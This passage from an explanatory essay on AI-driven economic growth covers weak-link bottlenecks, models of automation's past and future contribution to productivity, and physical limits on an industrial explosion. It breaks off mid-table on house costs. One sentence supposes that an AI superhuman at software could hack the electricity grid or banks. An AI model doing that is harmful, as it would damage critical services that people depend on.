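The second main result of Davidson and colleagues is that bottlenecks of this kind do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Their size depends on the elasticity. To keep AI's weight constant while the supply of human labour is fixed, the ratio of automated tasks to human tasks has to satisfy

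growth rate of f/(1−f) = (1 − elasticity) × growth rate of AI labour

When the elasticity is one, the right-hand side is zero, so no further automation is needed. When it is 0.5, the ratio has to double each time AI labour quadruples. The table continues the example.

| AI labour, compared with the start | AI's weight if it still does 20% of tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to keep a weight of 20% |
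|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 0.0025% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000025% | 99.6% |

In this example, the 13% threshold applies only at the start. By the time AI labour has grown 10,000-fold, AI has to do nearly all tasks, and people's remaining share has to keep shrinking. This is harder if the last tasks are the most difficult to automate, or if customers want a person to do them.

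Tasks this hard to substitute would also change the six-year simulation. Even if AI did all software research, AI's weight in the other three sectors would fall from 5% to about 0.05% once AI labour had grown a hundredfold, unless AI took on more of their tasks. The sum would fall from 1.33 to about 1.003, so software research would be barely above the threshold, with almost no contribution from the rest of the economy. An economic explosion would then require AI to spread through hardware research, general research and production about as quickly as it improved itself.

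## How tasks that stay slow hold back growth

An industry that improves very quickly tends to shrink as a share of the economy. The American economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, using the performing arts as his example. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces far more in an hour. Musicians' wages still have to rise roughly in line with factory wages, or few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of spending goes to the sector that isn't improving. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

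A slow-growing sector slows the whole economy because overall productivity growth is an average of each sector's growth, weighted by spending. Suppose people spend half their money on goods, whose productivity grows by 4% a year, and half on services, whose productivity never changes. Workers can move freely between the two sectors, and the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5.

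| Year | Share of spending on services | Growth of total output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0% | 1 |
| 50 | 73% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.5% | 3.1 |
| 150 | 95% | 0.2% | 3.6 |

After 150 years, workers in the goods sector are about 360 times as productive as at the start, but total output has not quadrupled and never will.

### Automation against the Baumol effect

Growth fades in this example because machines never become able to perform services. Aghion and colleagues asked what happens if machines keep taking over new tasks. In slides for the Hoover Institution (2025), Charles Jones says they treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began with looms and steam engines.

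In their model, production needs a fixed set of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Two forces act on capital's share of income. When machines take over a task, the share rises. As machines become more plentiful, what they produce gets cheaper and the share falls, which is the Baumol effect again. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the two forces balance in the long run. Capital's share settles down, and output per worker grows at a constant rate:

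growth of output per worker = x / (1 − σ)

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year and σ is 0.5, growth is 2% a year. It comes from the same number of workers concentrating on fewer and fewer tasks, even though neither people nor machines get any better at a given task.

This helps explain why two centuries of automation have not sped up growth, which Zeira's version of the Solow model could not explain. It also means that a long record of steady growth doesn't rule out machines eventually taking over nearly everything.

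### Why computers earn a smaller share of income

A chip today has tens of millions of times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but people's productivity has grown far less. Charles Jones writes in "A.I. and Our Economic Future" that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Economists use the term "weak links" for essential tasks like this that improve slowly and so limit total output.

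*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it as it got cheaper that its share of income rose. The share fell overall instead, as the theory predicts when σ is below one.

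The share rose for several years in the 1990s, so a wave of new uses can outweigh falling prices for a time. The figures come from official data released in December 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI data centres.

### What perfect automation of part of the economy would add

The same reasoning leads to a simple formula for how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely good at some of its tasks. Divide all tasks into those that machines will do perfectly, with output Y₁, and the rest, with output Y₀. Total output Y is given by

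Y^e = a₁ × Y₁^e + a₀ × Y₀^e, where e = (σ − 1)/σ

and a₁ and a₀ measure the importance of each group. Because σ is below one, e is negative.

Let s be the first group's share of total cost. In competitive markets, the remaining tasks' share is

1 − s = a₀ × (Y₀/Y)^e

Now let Y₁ become infinite. Raising infinity to a negative power gives zero, so the first group drops out of the equation and the new level of output, Y′, satisfies

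Y′^e = a₀ × Y₀^e = (1 − s) × Y^e

and therefore

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is one and the formula works like the average speed of a journey. If a stretch that took a third of the travel time became instant, the average speed would rise by only half, because the rest of the journey would take as long as before.

The table gives output after perfect automation, with output before it set to 1.

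| What machines do perfectly | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one third of GDP) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of GDP | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of GDP | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Infinite software would therefore raise GDP by 0.9% at a σ of 0.3, by 2% at 0.5 and by 6% at 0.75. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones says it would make people just 2% richer, which is the result for 0.5. The one-third figure for cognitive work assumes that labour earns two thirds of GDP and that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. Conversable Economist reports a version from the published essay in which AI replaces cognitive work worth half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%, which is the formula's result when σ is 0.2.

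For large shares of the economy, the result depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their March 2026 draft. They cite a review of many studies that found an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. These figures are upper limits for σ, because they include the extra flexibility that firms gain by moving tasks from people to machines. They are evidence against a σ of 0.75, but within the remaining range, perfect automation of cognitive work could still raise GDP by anything from a tenth to more than half.

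The formula also assumes that no workers or machines move into the remaining tasks, so the workers whom AI replaces produce nothing. If they and their equipment could all move to those tasks and do them equally well, output there would rise by half in the cognitive case. The total gain at a σ of 0.3 would then be 78% instead of 19%. Lawyers and programmers can't quickly become electricians and nurses, so the actual gain is probably between the two figures and moves towards the higher one as people retrain.

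Because of weak links, the dangers of AI may also arrive sooner than its benefits. In a Stanford podcast that McDowell (2026) introduces, Charles Jones describes a chain of 20 links. Making 17 of them infinitely strong achieves little while the other three stay weak, but breaking any one makes the chain useless. An AI that is superhuman only at software could therefore do great damage by hacking the electricity grid or the banks, long before it could make the economy much richer.

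### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how weak links have affected American growth since 1950. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs slightly less than a person. The switch itself saves almost nothing, because the two costs are nearly equal at that moment. The gain comes afterwards, since the machine keeps improving and the person would have improved very little. Growth in TFP is then

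TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline combines people's improvement at the tasks they do with every other source of productivity growth.

To separate the terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool rather than having research assistants search the literature on each industry. The tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. They averaged the answers.

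| Year | Share of business tasks done by machines |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% |
| 1975 | 55% |
| 2000 | 72% |
| 2023 | 81% |

This works out at about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, the formula from Aghion and colleagues' model attributes 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percentage points, of annual productivity growth in the tasks people do to workers concentrating on fewer tasks. That productivity grew by only 2.3% a year, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. Business TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

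These are bounds, and they assume that the tasks machines take over need at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as arithmetic, is often easy for machines, while work people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, is often hard for them.

They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. The machines' output would have become so plentiful and cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements would have hardly mattered. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87%.

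Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated 50% to 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, retail and software. In farming, a freeze in 1950 would have eliminated only 28%, partly because so much of the industry's income already went to land and machinery.

The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the gap between how fast machines and people improve would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the growth lost from freezing automation could be close to zero. The figure also depends on the choice of σ. The loss is 57% when σ is 0.1 and 134% when σ is 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation.

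The estimates have also changed a lot between drafts, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put machines' advantage at at least 5 points a year across the sectors, compared with 3 points in March. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

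### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti added research to the model to project future growth. Part of output funds research, and new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output and funds more research.

They ran the model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

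| | Past pattern continues | Whole economy behaves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement beyond people's, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth of income per person at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Infinite income | Only in the distant future, if machines can do every task | Before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

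In the slower simulation, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. The difference between the two comes from the strength of the feedback from output to research and back. Jones and Tonetti summarise it in a single number:

Φ = (people's improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

When total output grows by 1%, the research and automation it funds raise income per person by Φ%. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With people improving by 0.5% a year and total output growing by 3%, Φ is about 2 in the computing case and just below 1 in the historical case.

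The historical case is therefore very close to the threshold. With their exact figure of Φ = 0.95 and population growing 1% a year, income growth slowly approaches 19% a year. If Φ were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9%. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3 and machines took over tasks at the same pace, Φ would be about 1.3 and growth would eventually explode. Growth accelerates in both simulations, but the evidence behind them is too imprecise to determine how far.

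Even the computing case takes about 40 years to reach infinity. A one-variable version of the model, using the waiting-time formula for hyperbolic growth, gives 23 years. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow explosion to the weak links that machines still have to take over. In 2020 the simulated economy is already growing at twice the American trend, so the date of 2060 is better read as roughly 40 years after machines throughout the economy begin to improve as fast as computers.

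Later results in Charles Jones's slides from May 2026 show faster growth. In the computing case, growth starts at 4.7%, passes 7% in 2030 and reaches 13% in 2040, but in the historical case it is only a tenth of a point faster than before. A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor gives the elasticity in the revised paper as 0.2.

### What happens to the last 3% of tasks

Jones and Tonetti also modelled three ways automation could end. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, they never do 3% of tasks, and in the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the historical simulation, growth is practically the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. After that, full automation leads to explosive growth, while in the 3% case growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at the work only they can do.

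Capital's share of income eventually reaches 100% if all tasks are automated, but falls to zero if 3% of tasks always need people. In the second case, machines would do the other 97% of tasks, but their output would be so plentiful that it would cost almost nothing.

A few tasks that machines can never do would rule out an economic singularity in the strict sense, but would still leave room for very large gains in income. By ChatGPT's estimate, people did 19% of business tasks in 2023. If people did only 3% and machines did the rest at practically no cost, income per person in the model would rise about 18-fold, because everyone would be working on the few tasks that remained. That is equal to 145 years of growth at 2% a year. The calculation generously assumes that people are equally good at every remaining task.

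Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on doing some kinds of work for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Charles Jones points out that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US government's 2005 race for them.

### Bottlenecks inside research

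Weak links can slow the production of ideas as well as goods. To develop a cancer drug, for example, researchers have to identify a mutation, work out the structure of a protein, find a compound that acts on it and test the compound in cells, animals and people. Even if an AI solved the protein structure instantly, researchers would still have to test the compound. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Following Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful.

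A small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of research spending. If a laboratory spends 20% of its budget on machines and they become 1% more productive, research speeds up by 0.2%. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below one, that share falls as the machines improve, so each further improvement helps less. Giving machines more of the tasks raises the share again.

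The model also implies a limit to how much AI can speed up research by getting better at the same tasks. If AI does a share f of the tasks infinitely well, research is (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ)) times as fast as it would be with people alone.

| Share of research tasks that AI does | Largest speed-up, σ = 0.3 | Largest speed-up, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 7 times | 16 times |
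| 90% | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 720 times | 10,000 times |

The exponent is larger than in the formula for GDP because the laboratory can shift the money it saves through automation to the tasks that still need people. At these elasticities, superintelligence in half of all research tasks would at most quadruple the pace of research, so widening the range of research tasks AI can do matters more than making it better at a few. But if AI did 90% of the tasks, a decade's research might take a few months.

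These figures assume that money can buy faster progress on the remaining tasks. Money mostly can't speed up a clinical trial that must follow patients for five years, so the table is more plausible for software or mathematics than for medicine.

### Replies to the weak-links argument

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's work as a way to measure past automation but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy. Nothing in their model is specific to AI, and a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago.

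One of Coey's objections is that the model assumes new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, a task that holds back the whole economy becomes expensive, which gives firms a strong reason to automate it or to redesign their products to need less of it. This is a fair criticism, but firms had the same incentive in the past, and the historical rate of automation already reflects it. AI would change the forecast only if it made bottlenecks easier to automate or avoid than they used to be.

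Coey suggests that AI could make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work and to choose which ideas to test. That would change the numbers that describe how research responds to effort, which the model holds constant. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it can't represent AI that improves itself faster than it improves anything else. Davidson and colleagues do model that kind of feedback and find that AI can overcome bottlenecks if it takes over new tasks quickly enough.

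Another objection is that people and machines often do a task together. Jones and Tonetti assume that each task is done entirely by one or the other, so a computer never makes a person better at a human task. If AI helps nurses and electricians work faster, the weak links improve. The historical estimates suggest that this has mattered little, since people's improvement and all other sources of growth together come to about zero. But that finding depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If the true rate were half as high, the combined figure could be as much as 1.1% a year, and machines that help people could have contributed a substantial part of it.

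The July post on Bayesian Investor questions whether to rely on history at all. It expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this. METR has measured rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the post expects the same pattern in physical work. It predicts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030. It estimates that in the slower simulation this would not happen until the 2040s or later.

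On this view, the elasticity σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. The formula for perfect automation supports this in the extreme case, because the gain in output grows without limit as s, the automated share of the economy, approaches one, whatever the value of σ. Before then, σ matters a great deal. With 95% of the economy perfectly automated, output is only about twice its starting level if σ is 0.2, but 20 times if σ is 0.5.

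Most of the disagreement is therefore about when robots will be able to do the last essential human tasks, and economic history can't answer that. The evidence for 2030 is thin, because METR measures work done on computers and the post relies mainly on two papers on robot dexterity to extend the results to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation has the opposite weakness, since it assumes that general-purpose AI will spread no faster than the combine harvester and the barcode scanner did. Capable robots would also leave some weak links in place. The post predicts that those remaining after 2030 will mostly be physical constraints, such as the supply of energy.

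## Limits from energy, materials, construction and regulation

If robots could do every physical job, growth would depend on how long machines take to build more machines. A network of mines, power stations, factories and robots could expand by supplying one another, as industry already does with human help, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

### How long industry would take to copy itself

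The earlier model of full automation gave a growth rate of s × q − δ. If industry reinvests everything it makes, the saving rate s is one, and

doubling time = 0.69/(q − δ)

where q is the new capital that each unit of capital produces in a year and δ is the fraction that wears out. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate q from American manufacturing, which in 2022 used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. At that pace factories produce their own value in about two years. If new machines started work at once and nothing wore out, the stock would double in 1.4 years. Robots would cost something too, but factories could run day and night under better management, so Davidson and Hadshar settle on about a year or less.

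They get a similar answer from the price of robots. A humanoid robot that worked around the clock, twice as productively as a labourer on $40,000 a year, would do $240,000 of work annually. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories quickly stretches this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one. They call their work a rough research note, and at one point give the initial doubling time as "a few years". The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double.

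### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to start later than an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly, in three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. They estimate that this could double a typical worker's output and triple a typical firm's, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double output again. They round the total to a tenfold gain, which would happen only once. The estimate for firms is doubtful because the best firms may owe part of their lead to better equipment.

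In the second stage, robots run the factories. Their number doubles about once a year at first, then faster as experience makes them cheaper to build. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for the growth rate to double. If it takes three doublings and the first lasts a year, going from 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion would take about five years, and the last doublings would take hours. They think 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power 100 trillion robots. They give more weight to biological evidence than to this calculation. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they treat a doubling time of days or weeks as the fastest plausible.

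The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things even faster. All of this projected acceleration relies on extrapolating cost trends far beyond what anyone has observed. Factories and infrastructure might also get cheaper more slowly than robots, which Davidson and Hadshar call a big uncertainty.

### What American production data imply

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It uses US records from 2017 of what 398 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each one needs. With a single industry the calculation would be

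growth rate = (1 − a − d)/b

where a is the share of output used up as materials and energy, d the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and b the capital needed per unit of annual output. If a is 0.5, d is 0.05 and b is 0.75, the growth rate is 60%. With many industries, Binder looks for the mix that lets all of them grow together as fast as possible. Robots and AI do all the work, but technology otherwise stays the same.

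The table assumes that factories run around the clock, with pauses for maintenance. Each row adds a cost to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Existing kinds of equipment, with free labour | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months |
| Delays in building and installing equipment | 14 months |
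| People consuming part of the output | 26 months |

The last row means growth of 38% a year, a little above the usual threshold for explosive growth. At today's operating hours, growth would be 26%, below the threshold. The saving rate and operating hours therefore matter at least as much as the engineering. These figures measure physical output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, does not convert them into GDP because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful.

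Today's economy could not start at this pace, because it makes too few machines. Machinery is 1.1% of American output but would be 17% in the mix of output that grows fastest. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that output of electricity and other utilities would take four to five years to double after full automation, and about two years to double again.

### Energy

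Energy limits both the level of output and its growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. If output grew 30% a year and energy efficiency stayed constant, that would take 26 years. Other power sources would not remove the ceiling, because releasing much more energy than the Earth receives from the sun would make the planet too hot to live on.

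The growth rate is also limited because power stations take energy to build. Binder estimates that current solar panels take 1.6 years to produce the energy that went into them. At that rate, a solar grid cannot double in less than 13 months. An economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs, would double every 18 months, compared with 11 months on fossil fuels. Binder agrees with a reader that four hours of storage is too little, so the solar economy would take longer than 18 months to double.

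Better technology could greatly relax this limit. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes thin solar panels built to last one year instead of 25, which could generate the energy used to make them in about ten days. Energy supply could then double in ten days to a month, including the effects of factories and transport delays. The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and chips and robots might take longer to multiply than panels.

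### Minerals and land

Scarcer minerals mostly lower the growth rate, by making each tonne more expensive to extract. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne in an economy twice today's size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times today's size. Mining is such a small part of industry that more expensive metals would lower a growth rate of 79% by only about two percentage points. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring. Copper may eventually set a harder limit, because at concentrations below roughly 0.1% it is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

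Oil would cap the level of output if the economy kept depending on it. Building a second economy the size of today's would use 700 billion to a trillion barrels, and a fivefold expansion would need more than the roughly 1.5 trillion that remain recoverable. Switching to electricity would avoid this limit, but growth would be slower, as described above.

Land also limits how large the economy can get. Erdil and Besiroglu note that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. An economy growing by 30% a year would fill the rest in 16 years if it never used land more efficiently. It would slow down before then if machines were a poor substitute for land.

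### Construction time

Construction delays lower the growth rate but do not cap output. Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the economy grows, the more output it gives up by waiting. In Binder's model, an average delay of one year for buildings lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 14, and a two-year delay to 17. Builders use materials gradually, so an average delay of two years corresponds to about four years of construction. Most factories take one or two years to build, and Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days.

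Averages like these can hide one slow component. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that a shortage of precision gearboxes limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Suppliers can build more gearbox factories, so the shortage mainly delays the start of the scale-up. Some readers of Binder's series suspect that advanced chips would be a more lasting bottleneck. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital required, but has not studied them in detail. That doesn't answer the objection, because a small industry can still be very slow to expand.

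### How GATE models investment

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, treats haste as an extra cost. Its name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Investment buys chips and AI research, more computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so that households get the most benefit from consumption over time. Adding an amount I to a capital stock K costs

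total cost = I + a × I²/(2K)

where a is roughly the number of years in which the stock could double without serious extra expense. Dividing by I shows that the surcharge is a/2 times the rate of expansion. If a is one year, adding 30% to the stock in a year costs 15% extra, and doubling it costs 50% extra. No speed is impossible, but rapid growth wastes resources.

In Epoch AI's March 2025 model, investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Most of this spending would come before AI produced much of value. During automation, the world economy would grow by 6% to 60% a year, compared with its usual 3%.

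Epoch AI warns against treating these numbers as precise predictions. With the default settings, the world immediately spends 20% of its output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. The model understates growth because it omits technical progress outside AI, and overstates it because it assumes that AI can replace manual workers without robots. It also leaves out regulation and sets no separate limits on electricity supply or chip factories.

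*AI and explosive growth redux* adds investor uncertainty, research whose benefits partly go to competitors, and workers who cannot easily change jobs to Epoch AI's GATE model. Even with these additions, Epoch AI concluded that explosive growth could happen in more scenarios than it had expected. But GATE assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate any task, so the model cannot be used to test that assumption, which many sceptics reject.

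### Experiments that take real time

Slow experiments limit how quickly technology improves, and so how far growth can accelerate. Factories can still copy machines that already work, which is why Binder's doubling time of about a year requires no research. Shortening it to a few weeks would require new panels, robots and production methods, and engineers would have to build and test each of them.

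A larger economy could run more tests at once, but it could not shorten the slowest ones. Davidson and Hadshar expect progress in some fields to speed up only after industrial growth has supplied more equipment for experiments. Engineers could avoid some of the delay by changing what they build. For example, a solar panel meant to last one year does not need a 25-year durability test.

### Regulation as a brake

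A ban on deploying AI delays the start of AI-driven growth, slow permits for power stations reduce the growth rate, and a permanent rule that people must do certain essential tasks limits the level output can reach. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it. Training advanced AI takes so much computing power that governments can find and control the companies doing it. But as the cost of training falls, enforcement would need increasing surveillance, and each country would gain by going ahead while others held back. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, more than the regulation of nuclear power.

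Their main historical example is England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports, but smugglers still got people, machines and blueprints out. Binder similarly argues that one permissive country would be enough to start an industrial explosion.

The English case shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence about whether governments will allow robots to replace workers at home, where voters may object. A permissive country might also need chips and machine tools from countries that refuse to sell them.

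### Erdil and Besiroglu's weighing of the arguments

Erdil and Besiroglu's review covers these limits and several other objections. It begins with three reasons to expect explosive growth. One is that more output supports more research, which in turn raises output. Using a standard estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that growth would accelerate if doubling all workers and machines raised output by at least 60%.

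The second reason is that the number of AI workers could grow quickly even without new technology. In their model, growth reaches 30% a year if

saving rate = (cost of an AI worker/$150,000)^0.7

One estimate, based on the computing power of the human brain, puts the cost at $15,000. At that cost, the economy would have to save 20% of its output. If the brain's computing power were ten times higher than assumed, the economy would have to save all of its output. The estimate excludes robots, and adding $25,000 per worker for them would raise the required saving rate to 40%.

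The third reason is that automation could bring a very large one-off gain. If people still did 10% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold once everyone had moved to those tasks.

Against these they set nine objections, and judge how likely each one is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
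|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | 10–33% |
| Slow progress in automation | 10–33% |
| AI too unreliable or unsafe to deploy widely | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% |
| Preference for goods and services from people | 1–10% |
| Past technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

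No single objection looks decisive, but together they matter. If they were independent, the chance that none of them applied would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are correlated, because very capable AI would help overcome many bottlenecks at once, which makes it more likely that all the objections fail. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33% to 66%) if AI that can do nearly all work arrives in that time. They think high confidence is unwarranted in either direction and any probability below 20% is unreasonably low. These figures are judgements, not model results.

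### What the critics dispute

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond reviews this work and an earlier report by Tom Davidson. He considers both useful as thought experiments but limited in their methods. He expects AI to transform the economy, but with growth far below their projections. His criticism applies most directly to the argument from growth theory, which extends equations about research and output well beyond past experience. It applies less to Binder's estimate, which uses records of what factories buy and does not depend on a theory of how ideas arise.

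In the debate with Besiroglu, Clancy's argument from past automation is a version of the objection about past technologies. Erdil and Besiroglu give that objection less than a 10% chance, but only if AI can do nearly all work. Clancy's examples are better evidence about whether, and how quickly, automation will get that far. Binder accepts that this is the point of disagreement, and describes the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen.

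## What would become abundant and what would stay scarce

Most growth models treat output as a single good, so they can show output growing a thousandfold but not which goods would get cheap. The supply of some things, such as beaches, can't grow with the economy. People who predict abundance have had different goods in mind and different reasons for expecting them to get cheaper.

### What people have expected to become cheap

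In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) imagined an eightfold rise in living standards from compound interest and steady technical progress alone. He thought farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the labour they then used. These gains would be enough for abundance because he counted only what he called absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have. He thought relative needs, which are for things that make people feel superior to others, might be insatiable because the standard rises with everyone's income.

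Keynes imagined a 15-hour working week that would share out the remaining work. American incomes have grown at roughly the pace he expected, but the short week has not arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that this is because the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Relative needs may also be part of the reason, because people who want to keep up with richer neighbours have to keep working.

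The engineer K. Eric Drexler expected abundance in manufactured goods. *Radical Abundance* (Drexler, 2013) describes atomically precise manufacturing, in which trillions of tiny machines inside a desktop factory would arrange atoms and molecules into products such as computers, aircraft parts and rolls of solar film. These goods would be cheap partly because the factories could use common elements such as carbon and oxygen instead of rarer materials, according to The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space*. Drexler warned that the path to this technology would not be short. In a later post, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he calls AI pivotal and physical technologies secondary.

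Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argues in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that AI will lower prices because labour is the main cost at many stages of production. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and thinks that with both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He says the cost of intelligence should approach the cost of the electricity it uses once machines build the data centres. He also says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity for a thousand queries would cost about 3 cents. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) uses "abundance" more narrowly, to mean more capable AI that more people can afford.

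Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects discovery to multiply most. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, in a passage that AI for Less Suffering quotes. That would bring new medicines before cheap houses. Amodei compares plentiful intelligence to extra pilots in an air force that has run out of planes. The limits he lists include slow experiments, missing data and people who resist change.

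Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes the broadest claim. He predicts that by 2036 AI and robots will produce more than people can consume, so money will no longer matter (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Fortune (2025) lists houses, food, health care and education among the things robots would have to supply at almost no cost. According to TechNewsWorld, Musk reasons that a machine able to do any human task removes the cost of labour, leaving only the cost of raw materials and energy.

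### Why free labour does not make a house free

Musk's reasoning leaves out land. In a competitive market, a product's price is roughly the total cost of its inputs, so cheaper labour reduces only the labour part of the price. As more inputs become cheap, the price falls towards the cost of whichever input stays scarce.

The split below, invented for illustration, breaks down the price of a new house that sells for $400,000. It counts the work and energy used to make bricks, timber and pipes as labour and energy, and it ignores profit and interest.

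| Input | Today | Labour costs 90% less | Energy also costs 90% less | Land also triples in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $230,000 | $23,000 | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| Energy | $40,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Raw materials | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
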